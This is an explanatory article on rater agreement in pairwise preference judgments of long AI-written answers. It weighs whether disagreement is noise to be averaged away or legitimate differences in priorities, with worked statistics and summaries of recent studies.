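# Whether low rater agreement on long answers is noise or a legitimate difference in priorities

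## What rater agreement measures and how low it is on long answers

Language models now write long answers to open questions, from a paragraph to several pages, where no single wording is correct. To find out which answers are good, researchers ask raters to read two answers to the same question and give an overall preference, which is a single judgment of which answer is better. Raters often disagree about long answers, even when they are experts in the subject, and researchers differ over what the disagreement means.

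Two raters might compare the same two answers to a question about treatments for sleep apnoea. One answer is three pages long and covers every major trial, but has a wrong figure on page two. The other is half a page long and accurate, but leaves out several treatments. One rater picks the long answer and the other picks the short one. One of them may have made a mistake, for example by missing the wrong figure or being tired, in which case the disagreement is noise and more ratings would average it away. Or both may have read carefully but have different priorities, one caring most about completeness and the other about factuality and concision, in which case neither is wrong. Or neither may have had a settled preference, and each chose only because the task required it.

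### Collecting and using overall preferences

The procedure varies from study to study. For *OpenScholar* (2024), a system that answers questions about scientific literature, Asai, He and colleagues showed experts a question, a model's answer and an answer written by another expert. The experts picked one or declared a tie, and spent about five minutes on each comparison. Other teams have raters score each answer separately. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 100 tasks for AI agents that search the web and write reports. Three experts scored each report in a sample of 50 tasks, and the team used the average scores to work out which report in each pair the experts preferred. Reading one such report thoroughly takes 30 to 60 minutes, which helps explain why these studies seldom have more than three raters per item. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026)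 is a larger collection, with 1.3 million human preferences between long answers.

The simplest use of these verdicts is to rank systems. A team counts how often each system's answers win, or fits a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry, as in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), to turn wins and losses into one score per system. When raters give scores instead, teams usually take the mean. *DRBench Pro* (2026) had three raters mark each report from 1 to 10 and used their mean as the human reference, averaging out any differences between them.

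Developers also use raters' preferences to train models. They first train a reward model to give the answer raters preferred in each pair a higher score than the other. They then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies a variant of this to long reports. Sixteen experts judged 5,651 pairs of reports, with at least three experts per pair, and a majority vote decided which report was better. The team trained a model to write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, for each question. A second language model scored both reports against the rubric, and the rubric received +1 if the report the experts preferred scored higher and −1 if it did not. A 2–1 vote therefore counts as much as a 3–0 vote, and the experts split on about 42% of the pairs.

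### Percentage agreement and kappa

The plainest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which two raters gave the same verdict. Its weakness is that raters sometimes match by luck. Two people who flip coins over every pair of answers will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would match if each chose the first answer as often as they really do, but regardless of which pair they were judging. Kappa is 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match only as often as expected, and negative when they match less often than that.

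Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs, each picks the first answer 50 times, and they agree on 70 pairs. Chance alone would make them agree on 50, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

Now suppose that each rater picks the first answer on 90 of 100 pairs and that they agree on 84 pairs. Although this looks better, two inattentive raters with the same habit would both pick the first answer on 81 pairs (0.9 × 0.9) and both pick the second on 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so expected agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The score is low because the raters seldom agreed on the second answer. Each picked it ten times, but they both picked it on only two pairs, while the other 82 agreements were on the first answer.

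Real data can be even more lopsided. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) had two raters check whether 400 requests to an AI assistant were natural and answerable. One rater rejected three, the other rejected six, and no request appeared on both lists. They agreed 97.75% of the time, against 97.77% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.010. In *MARCH* (2025), nearly all raters answered "Yes" on the quality of long answers, and kappa was low. The team concluded that the raters were consistent and that the low score did not reflect genuine disagreement. *SpecEval* (2025) likewise attributes its low kappas to one dominant label. That defence is fair but incomplete. Lu and colleagues conclude, more carefully, that agreement on the common verdict does not establish agreement on the exceptions. If almost every answer passes, the data contain very little evidence about whether two raters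 would reject the same bad one.

Cohen's kappa, described above, is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends it to three or more, who can differ from item to item. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows for missing ratings and can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. *PaperArena* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.83 for three experts who checked a sample of its research questions.

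### Published figures for long research answers

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares the agreement figures that several teams had published for long research answers and adds one from its own experiment. Besides the two studies already described, the comparison includes *ResearchQA* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which takes its questions from survey articles in 75 fields, and *DeepResearchGym* (Coelho, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a shared test environment for research agents.

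| Study | Agreement between raters | Choices open to raters | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 55.0% | Rank three reports, ties allowed | Six systems, several close in quality |
| *OpenScholar* | 68% | Either answer, or a tie | A model's answer and an expert's |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 68.4% | Scores, later turned into preferences | Four research agents |
| *ResearchQA* | 84% | Left, right, tie or both bad | Two systems that retrieve papers |
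| *DeepResearchGym* | kappa 0.87 | Either report, no ties | Seven systems, two built for short answers |

Two other studies fall in the middle of this range. Experts agreed on 69.8% of report pairs in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests reports that combine text and images. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports 71.4% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428, nearly the same as in the first worked example above. Its kappa ranged from 0.503 on law and regulation to 0.348 on the arts.

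We can learn less about the raters from the spread of 55% to 84% than it seems, because the studies counted different things. One difference is how they handled ties. When one rater calls a tie and the other prefers the left answer, a strict count records a disagreement, although the two may almost agree. Merging ties raised the *OpenScholar* figure only from 68% to 70%. Hwang and colleagues report that half credit for such cases raises their figure from 55.0% to 82.9%, but half credit on the 45% of pairs in dispute could add at most 22.5 points, so the more lenient count must involve something else as well. Raters in *DeepResearchGym* had to choose one answer, so there were no ties to count.

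The meaning of an agreement percentage depends on how many options the raters had. With two options in equal use, chance alone gives 50% agreement, so 55% amounts to a kappa of just 0.10. With three options in equal use, chance gives 33%, and the same 55% amounts to a kappa of about 0.33. A kappa of 0.87 on evenly split two-way choices means that raters agreed about 93.5% of the time, so the last row of the table is much further from the others than it looks. The 84% in *ResearchQA* is hard to interpret because its raters had four options, but the paper reports the figure as a ceiling for automatic judges scored against two-way labels. The field with the most data, natural language processing, supplied only 68 of those labels. *ResearchQA* also used a language model to screen out questions on which experts were expected to differ, so its agreement figure will not carry over to the questions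 that people usually ask.

Agreement also depends on the gap in quality between the answers, since almost anyone can tell a thorough report from a three-line reply. *DeepResearchGym* deliberately included two systems built for short answers, as a lower bound, and its seven raters were all co-authors, who presumably shared an idea of what a good report looks like. The rubric study's team instead threw out reports with evident errors and had experts compare only the two best that remained. Hwang and colleagues also found higher agreement when they limited the comparison to systems further apart in quality. Equally careful raters could therefore produce a kappa of 0.87 on easy pairs and 0.43 on hard pairs.

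Agreement between raters does not limit how well an LLM judge, a language model that stands in for a human rater, can match their pooled verdict, though teams often treat it as a ceiling. The judge in *DeepResearch Bench* matched the experts' averaged preferences on 71.3% of pairs, while the experts' agreement with one another was 68.4%. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* the figures were 73.5% and 69.8%. This is possible because a judge that always sided with the majority would score 100%, however divided the raters were.

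### Stable rankings from divided raters

A ranking of systems can be reliable even when agreement on single items is low. Suppose system A is slightly better than system B, and each vote on any pair of their answers has a 60% chance of going to A, independently of the other votes. Two raters will then agree on 52% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Chance predicts the same agreement from a 60–40 split, so kappa is 0 if we count votes by system. Yet after 1,000 votes, A's share will almost certainly lie between 55% and 65%, and a second panel of the same size would also rank A first.

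In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research ideas that language models had generated, and they agreed on the better idea in only 56.8% of pairs. (The study also gives an alpha of about 0.60. A two-way choice with 56.8% agreement would give roughly 0.14, so the two figures presumably treat ties differently.) The team then recomputed the ranking 200 times, each time dropping a random half of the raters. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.980 with the ranking from all raters, where 1 would mean an identical order.

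LLM judges show the same gap between agreement on items and agreement on systems. With a plain prompt, the judge in *DeepResearch Bench* matched the experts on only 58.9% of pairs, but its average scores for the four agents correlated with the experts' averages at 0.989. A high correlation is easy to get with only four systems, especially when some are clearly better than others. The experts were also badly divided on many tasks. On 13 of the 50, the four reports' average scores differed by less than the scatter among raters alone would predict, and *DeepResearch Bench* excluded those tasks from its task-by-task correlations.

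Whether low agreement matters depends partly on how the ratings are used. With enough votes, raters can disagree often and still show which of two systems is better. Judging which of two particular answers is better requires higher agreement, and reward models have to learn from such judgments. A ranking that stays stable when half of the raters are dropped at random doesn't show that the disagreement was noise, because the panel's mix of tastes stays much the same. The ranking would hold steady even if raters had firm and opposite priorities, but a panel with a different mix might rank the systems differently.

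An agreement score can't show why raters disagree, as three invented panels illustrate. In the first, every pair has a better answer, and each rater independently picks the worse one 18% of the time. In the second, nobody makes mistakes, but half of the raters always prefer the more complete answer and half the more concise one, and these are different answers on 60% of pairs. In the third, all raters prefer the same answer on 40% of pairs and have no real preference on the rest, where they choose at random. If choices split evenly between first and second answers, all three panels will have about 70% agreement and a kappa of about 0.40.

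## The view that disagreement is error to be averaged away

Suppose one of the two answers about sleep apnoea really is better. Most raters will usually see this, but each will sometimes make a mistake, for their own reasons. People who see disagreement this way treat a rating as a true label plus some error. They recommend collecting more ratings and averaging them, as one would with readings from an imprecise instrument.

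### Why a majority can be right when raters often disagree

Suppose each rater picks the better answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so they agree on only 58% of pairs. If choices split evenly between first and second answers, kappa is 0.16. Yet a majority of five such raters is right about 84% of the time, because at least three of them would have to be wrong on the same pair for the majority to be wrong.

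| Each rater is right | Two raters agree | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 58% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% | 68% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. As Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems*, he assumed that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Larger groups are then more reliable than smaller ones, and very large groups are almost certain to be right.

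The arithmetic also runs backwards, from agreement to accuracy. If each rater is right with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

The experts who compared reports for the study of query-specific rubrics agreed 71.4% of the time. On this model, each was right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, which is respectable for a kappa of 0.43. In a 2–1 vote, two opposing votes cancel out, so the majority is only as reliable as a single rater (83%), while a unanimous three would be right about 99% of the time. The study gave both kinds of vote the same weight in training, which is hard to justify even if all disagreement is error.

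A low agreement score doesn't prove that the pooled labels are bad. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) argued that standard agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good labels, and recommended a statistical model of the raters instead. They made this argument for the task of labelling which sense of a word a sentence uses.

### The Dawid–Skene method

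A majority vote treats a careful rater and a careless one alike. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to tell them apart without an answer key, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They had patient records in mind, where many entries contain errors and nobody knows the true values. For pairs of answers, the method works like this:

1. Guess which answer is better in each pair, usually by majority vote.
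2. Treat the guesses as true and count each rater's errors. How often does this rater pick the first answer when the first is better, and how often when the second is better? Count also how often each answer is the better one overall.
3. Go back to each pair. For each possible truth, take its overall frequency and multiply it by the probability that each rater would give the verdict they gave if it were true. Scale the results so that they add up to 1.
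4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures settle.

Suppose one rater prefers answer A and two prefer B. If the first rater is right 95% of the time, that vote multiplies the odds of A by 19 (0.95 / 0.05). If the other two are each right 65% of the time, their votes together multiply the odds of B by about 3.4. Starting from even odds, the probability that A is better is about 85%, so the method selects A even though most raters preferred B.

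Because step 2 counts errors separately for each true label, the method also corrects for habits such as favoring the first answer. For example, if a rater picks the first answer on 90% of pairs where it is better and on 50% of pairs where it is worse, a vote for the first answer is weak evidence (a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8), but a vote for the second is fairly strong evidence (0.5 / 0.1 = 5).

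*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same alternating steps to preferences used to train language models. It allows the true label to be a tie and drops the pairs it infers to be ties, so it doesn't have to pick a winner between two equally good answers.

The method needs many ratings from each person to estimate their error rates. The rubric study would have enough, since its 16 experts must have made over 1,000 judgments each on average, but few studies of long answers collect anywhere near that many. The method also assumes that, among answers with the same true label, raters make errors independently of each other (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024).

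### An estimate of 78% accuracy from an alpha of 0.33

A recent example comes from a competition on story similarity, not from ratings of long answers. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, asked 12 experienced raters to read a short plot summary and decide which of two others told a more similar story. The team had kept only the cases on which two language models disagreed. Two raters agreed on 831 of 1,237 cases, which gave an alpha of 0.33.

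The team then applied a simplified Dawid–Skene model, which treats all raters as equally accurate and all cases as equally hard. Raters picked the first story about 58% of the time. After correcting for this bias, the team estimated that each rater was right 78% of the time. When two raters agreed, their verdict would be right almost 92% of the time. In another 208 cases a third rater broke the tie, and the expected accuracy was 78%. The average over the released labels is 89%, which the team calls an upper bound because the model's assumptions do not fully hold.

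The alpha of 0.33 and the 89% accuracy come from the same ratings, although the first looks much worse. The formula above derives 79% accuracy from 67% agreement alone, and nobody checked the raters against an independent answer key. The estimate is valid if each case has a right answer and the raters' errors are independent, but it provides no evidence that either condition is met.

Hatzel and colleagues found evidence that fits this view rather badly. When they re-examined cases that were hard for the competing AI systems, they found no clear rating errors, only highly ambiguous stories. Two competing teams had new raters judge 39 and 50 of the cases and got alphas of 0.31 and 0.32. If careless raters had caused the low agreement, new raters should have produced a different score, though these samples are small. Hatzel and colleagues call the task subjective, mainly because they told raters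 to consider the course of action, the outcome and the theme, but not how to weigh them.

### Direct evidence of carelessness and difficulty

Some raters are careless. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood hired 124 people through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, to mark errors in one-line hotel highlights. The raters could check each highlight against the hotel's description, so most of these judgments had a right answer. The team ran three pilots and promised a bonus for passing two attention checks, one of which claimed that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the raters passed. In-house experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. The problem was worse with longer descriptions, and the team suspects that raters who couldn't quickly find a fact marked it as false. Someone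 checking a three-page answer has much more to search through, though the experts in most studies of long research answers are presumably more diligent.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how raters read. They recruited 300 people on Prolific to judge 1,000 pairs of replies from an AI assistant, with ten pairs per person and three raters per pair. The text was blurry except where the rater pointed the mouse, so the team could track the rater's reading word by word. The replies averaged 130 to 140 words, and the team left out the longest tenth of the items. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was 0.25.

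Raters re-read something in 54% of trials, and they did so more often when they agreed with the other raters, as we would expect if care removes errors. But 74% of those who re-read looked last at the answer they chose, so re-reading may just be a final check by people who had found the choice easy.

Raters who disagreed were more likely than those who agreed to switch back and forth between the two answers. They read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and covered about the same share of the text (57% compared with 58%). Careless raters should have read faster and covered less. The differences are small, but they suggest hard choices more than inattention.

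The error view can allow for hard choices, but averaging then requires many more raters. If two answers are so close that each rater has only a 55% chance of picking the better one, a majority of nine is right just 62% of the time, and reaching 90% takes roughly 160 raters. At 30 to 60 minutes per report, nobody will pay for that many. Raters would also be slow and waver if both answers had real merits and they were unsure which merit mattered more.

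### How much better task design can remove

Preventing rating errors takes less effort than adding raters to outvote them. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and argue that good practice removes much of it. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds with feedback, and short sessions so that raters don't tire. They also recommend running a small pilot, then checking whether clearer instructions would settle the disagreements.

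They warn against making the rules for raters too exact. Researchers at UCLA once wrote such detailed rules for classifying violence on television that their raters agreed very well but no longer used common sense, and put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Their test for whether disagreement is noise or signal depends on the kind of task, and they adapt it from earlier work on content analysis:

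- **Manifest content** is there on the surface, like the number of times a name appears in a document. Disagreement means that somebody made a mistake.
- **Latent pattern content** can be well defined in guidelines but leaves room for reasonable disagreement, as when an image is truly ambiguous.
- **Latent projective content** requires raters to draw on their own experience and beliefs, as in deciding whether a remark is sexist. Here researchers should keep the disagreement and study it.

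A long answer mixes these kinds of content. Whether it gives the wrong figure for a trial is close to manifest content, but whether that mistake matters more than three missing treatments depends on what the rater thinks an answer is for. An overall preference can therefore reflect both noise and a real difference in priorities. The test classifies tasks, but it can't show whether noise or priorities produced a particular split vote.

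Kraus and Kroll followed their own advice in a case study. They gave 86 people an example and a practice question, then asked them whether answering certain questions would require opinions or values. After they dropped the six people who failed an attention check, alpha among the remaining 80 was only 0.21. Two automatic classifiers had disagreed on all 50 questions, so the low agreement is unsurprising. The study had no untrained comparison group, so we can't tell how much disagreement the design removed, but a lot remained.

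### Errors that raters share

Averaging cancels errors only if raters make different ones. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on 80% of pairs. On the other 20%, the worse answer contains a fluent falsehood that most people miss, and each rater is right only 30% of the time. The average rater is right 70% of the time overall. But a majority of nine is right on only about 80% of pairs, compared with 90% if each rater had a 70% chance of being right on every pair, and adding more raters barely helps. On the pairs with the falsehood, a majority of nine is right only about 10% of the time, while a single rater is right 30% of the time.

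The agreement score does not reveal this. It rises from 58% to 66% because raters who miss the same falsehood agree with each other. Putting 66% into the formula above would imply that each rater was right 78% of the time and that a majority of nine would be right 97% of the time.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result that, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared circumstances make its members more likely to be wrong than right. Milder shared influences only slow the gains from adding raters. If the correlation between votes is γ, n raters are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, nine raters are equivalent to five independent ones, and a thousand to about ten. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly conclude that adding jurors will not help if an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on camera.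 They still expect larger groups to do better on the whole if misleading cases are the exception.

Long answers give raters many chances to make the same mistake. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preferences give too little weight to factuality, and that an assertive tone distorts how raters judge errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators trusted fluent, well-organised answers, skimmed them and had trouble spotting contradictions. De Langis and colleagues tracked raters and found that they skipped more and more words towards the end of each answer. If most raters skip the end, most will miss a mistake there and agree on a rating that ignores it.

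The Dawid–Skene method can make this worse. If four of five raters regularly miss a certain kind of mistake and the fifth catches it, step 2 counts the fifth rater's verdicts as errors and step 3 gives them less weight. Adding LLM judges does not guarantee independence, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that they share errors too. Of the combinations it tested, mixing leading commercial models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, gave the most independent evidence.

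### Whether there is a single right answer

All of these methods assume that each pair has one true label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated what happens when that is false. The simulation had 150 artificial raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and 500 items with two possible labels. On some items the groups had different true opinions, and raters in both groups sometimes answered at random. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods recovered the larger group's opinions well, but they got the smaller group's opinions wrong more often as the share of items on which the groups disagreed rose.

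One of these methods, MACE, also misjudged the raters. Its estimates of their reliability had a correlation of 0.58 with their true reliability, compared with 0.81 for a newer model that allowed each group its own true label. A researcher using MACE could conclude that careful raters who disagreed were poor raters. The simulation assumes that the groups have real differences of opinion, so it shows the error that results from ignoring those differences but not how common they are.

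Defenders of averaging can reply that whether a right answer exists depends on the question. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that British voters asked whether they prefer to stay in the European Union are being asked to report their wishes, while asking whether membership is better for the country suggests that they could be wrong. Likewise, raters can hardly be wrong about which answer they like, unless they misread it, but they can be wrong about which would better help a newly diagnosed patient choose a treatment.

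Another reply defines the true label as whatever most people would prefer after reading carefully. Raters can still make errors under this definition, because people can misjudge even their own preferences. A large panel will probably find the majority's preference. But a rater who reads carefully and prefers the other answer has made no mistake, and the true label could differ between populations of raters.

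## The view that raters legitimately weigh qualities differently

Two careful raters can prefer different answers to a question about sleep apnoea because they want different things from an answer. Researchers who explain disagreement this way often treat an overall preference as a weighted sum. A rater scores each answer on several qualities, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that quality matters to them, and prefers the answer with the higher total.

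### How raters can agree on every quality and disagree overall

Suppose answer A is thorough but long, while answer B is short but leaves things out. A researcher writing a review and a doctor between appointments read both answers and agree on each one's scores out of 10 for completeness, factuality and concision. The researcher weights those qualities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the doctor weights them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

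| | Completeness | Factuality | Concision | Researcher's total | Doctor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 7 | 3 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Answer B | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

The researcher's total for A, for example, is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.8. The researcher prefers A and the doctor prefers B, and neither has made a mistake. Asking a hundred more people would show how many share each one's priorities, but not which of the two is right.

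The difference in priorities can be much smaller than this. Keep the weight on factuality at 0.3 and let c be the weight on completeness, so that concision gets 0.7 − c. A scores 4 points more than B on completeness, 1 less on factuality and 6 less on concision, so A's lead in the total is

4c − 0.3 − 6(0.7 − c) = 10c − 4.5

Answer A wins if c, the weight on completeness, is above 0.45. Two raters with completeness weights of 0.44 and 0.46 have nearly the same priorities but give opposite verdicts. Both would find the choice hard because the two answers' weighted totals are almost equal. An answer that is better on every quality wins whatever the weights, so priorities affect the verdict only when each answer is better on at least one quality.

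If raters disagree mainly because they weigh qualities differently, they should agree more about single qualities than about which answer is better overall. Each rater should also choose the same answer when shown a pair again, and favor the same qualities from one pair to the next, which random errors would not cause.

### Schools of thought among essay graders

Examiners faced this problem with student essays long before people rated AI answers. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, compared the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays. The readers agreed considerably, but there were also tentative signs of three groups, each with its own standards of good writing. Torgerson and Green warned that these groups might be due to chance.

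The same organisation, the Educational Testing Service in the United States, followed with a much larger study. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) collected grades on 300 papers by college freshmen from 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. They wanted to see how people grade when nobody controls their standards. They found that 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

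Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found a substantial core of agreement about merit, along with five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences between readers.

This is good evidence that experienced readers can have different standards, but not that those standards explain most disagreement. The study put more than half of the variability in grades into a single category that combined random error with preferences particular to one reader. A preference that the reader would stand by is a priority, even if nobody else shares it, so priorities could account for a little more of the variability than the five schools suggest, or a lot more.

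Averaging would still have produced very stable grades. If two readers' grades typically correlate at 0.31, the standard formula for pooled scores implies that the average grades from two panels of 53 readers would correlate at about 0.96, provided both panels contained the same mix of schools.

### Experts' reasons for preferring an answer

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, applied this explanation to long answers. They hired 13 experts in seven fields to compare 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, and collected 260 judgments. Half or slightly more of the pairs contained an answer by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and a popular human answer. The rest contained two human answers. Most answers were only about a paragraph long, with an average of about 100 words, but the experts spent 15 to 30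 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph to justify each choice.

Agreement among experts, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. The other three fields had only one expert each, so these figures come from 80 questions. Xu and colleagues write that this disagreement is "not a failure of one of the experts". They argue that experts disagree because they value the properties of an answer differently, and that how to value them is highly subjective. They conclude that an overall score for a long answer is not meaningful.

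The agreement figures don't establish that raters legitimately weigh qualities differently. Xu and colleagues estimate that two experts agreed about 80% of the time. The error view's formula gives the same rate if every pair has a better answer and each expert picks it 89% of the time. The case for different priorities has to come from the experts' reasons.

To study those reasons, the team took 50 of the experts' justifications and 50 from crowdworkers who had compared answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions. They noted which qualities each justification mentioned and which of them decided the choice:

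- Experts mentioned factuality in 36 justifications, and crowdworkers in 20.
- Completeness was decisive for experts 12 times, and for crowdworkers 6 times.
- Ease of understanding was the most common decisive quality in both groups, and equally common in each.
- Crowdworkers were far more likely to base their choice on concision or on specific details.

These counts suggest that people look for different things in an answer. However, they compare experts with crowdworkers, not with other experts, and the two groups judged different questions. Xu and colleagues rely on several examples as evidence that experts disagree with each other.

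The rating form may also have shaped what the experts wrote. It asked them to comment, where relevant, on false assumptions in the question, unanswered parts of it, grammar, ease of reading, irrelevant information and factual errors, but it did not list concision. This could partly explain why experts mentioned completeness and factuality so often and concision so seldom.

A more basic worry is that people may choose first and find reasons later. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between short AI replies and then explain their choices. On four of the 20 trials, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply. Someone who has spent 20 minutes on a question in their own field would probably notice more often, but a fluent justification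 is still weak evidence of what caused a choice.

In the reading study by de Langis and colleagues, raters picked a reason for each choice, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". If stated priorities explained much of the disagreement, the reasons people gave should be clearly linked to whether they agreed. The link fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), even with about 3,000 judgments.

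### Five experts and their own ratings

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to judge reports by six AI research systems. The experts rated separate qualities and also gave an overall preference. The reports answered real users' questions about computer science, taken from a benchmark.

The team's figure of 55.0% agreement comes from its main experiment, in which experts gave gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports on the same question. The team told them to use their own preferences. Two experts judged each of the 200 sets, and each set took 45 to 50 minutes.

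Agreement depended on which systems the team compared. It was 73.1% for the best and worst of the six, 64.1% for one strong, one middling and one weak system, 57.0% for the best three, and 55.3% for the best two. Both views predict this pattern, since mistakes and small differences in priorities are each more likely to change the winner when two reports are close in quality.

The team then ran two smaller experiments with separate ratings. Experts marked irrelevant paragraphs, rated whether the report covered everything they expected, checked whether citations supported five to eight central claims, and ranked the reports overall. In the near-expert experiment, the four computer scientists each picked five questions from the benchmark, preferring those within their expertise. In the deep-expert experiment, all five experts wrote five questions about topics they knew intimately, often from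 their own research.

Only one expert judged each report in these experiments, so they provide no figures for agreement between raters. What Hwang and colleagues measured was how often an LLM judge and an expert picked the same winner. They compared the judge's score for each quality with the expert's overall preference, and then with the expert's rating of the same quality:

| Judge's score | Overall preference, near-experts | Overall preference, deep experts | Same quality, near-experts | Same quality, deep experts |
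|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 25.0% | 25.3% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citations support the claim | 53.3% | 49.3% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Claims have full support | 43.3% | 49.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The judge's completeness score poorly predicted which report an expert preferred, but it was much better at predicting which report the expert thought was more complete. That makes sense if completeness is only one part of an overall preference. It doesn't show that experts weigh qualities differently, because five experts with identical priorities could have produced the same table.

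The average of the judge's four scores matched near-experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs and deep experts' on 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues infer that LLM judges resemble near-experts more than deep experts. But these figures come from only 60 pairs for near-experts and 75 for deep experts, on different questions, and a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

A follow-up gives better evidence that expertise matters. Experts reviewed 151 passages from 20 reports where they and the LLM judge had disagreed about relevance, and saw the judge's reasoning if it was available. They could keep their verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their verdict 15% to 17% of the time, but near-experts were more likely to switch, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. So the people who knew most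 about a topic were often the least inclined to say that one verdict was right. The deep experts had also written the questions, and may have known that another reader could want something else from the answer.

The most direct evidence about priorities comes from comparing each expert's overall preferences with their own ratings of separate qualities. One expert, called FancyFox in the paper, tended to prefer reports they had rated relevant and complete. Another, WoolyCat, favoured full citation support for claims, as well as relevance. Experts also differed in how closely their preferences followed their ratings of informativeness, background, organisation and flow. Hwang and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from each expert's own notion of a good answer rather than from random noise.

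The conclusion is plausible, but the two experiments were too small to establish it. They gave each computer scientist ten questions, or 30 pairs of reports, and the mathematician five, or 15 pairs. The pairs are also not independent, since someone who prefers report A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C.

Suppose all five experts gave equal weight to the four qualities in the table. With so few comparisons, chance would decide which quality appeared to matter most to each expert. If each quality were equally likely to rank first, all five experts would have the same top quality in only one of every 256 repetitions of the study, on average. We should therefore expect some variety even among people with identical priorities.

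The experts also judged different questions. If FancyFox's reports differed mainly in completeness and WoolyCat's mainly in citations, the two would seem to have different priorities even if they would agree on every report. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are small. A stronger test would have several experts judge the same pairs of reports, estimate each expert's weights from half of the pairs, and check whether those weights predicted that expert's choices on the other half better than the group's average weights did.

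### Raters who judged the same texts

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closer to that test. Seven undergraduates studying English or psychology read the same 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. For each pair, they chose the better story overall and on each of five qualities (authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity). They could not declare a tie. The team then estimated how much weight each reader gave to each quality.

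Another version of the paper, also titled *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), gives the formula. It turns the weighted sum into a probability, which leaves room for slips:

P(reader *a* prefers a given story in pair *i*) = σ(β<sub>a,0</sub> + Σ β<sub>a,m</sub> x<sub>a,i,m</sub>)

Here x is reader *a*'s own verdict on quality *m*, and β is how strongly that verdict predicts the reader's overall choice. The baseline β₀ does not depend on the qualities. The function σ converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. Each reader has their own β values, which represent their priorities.

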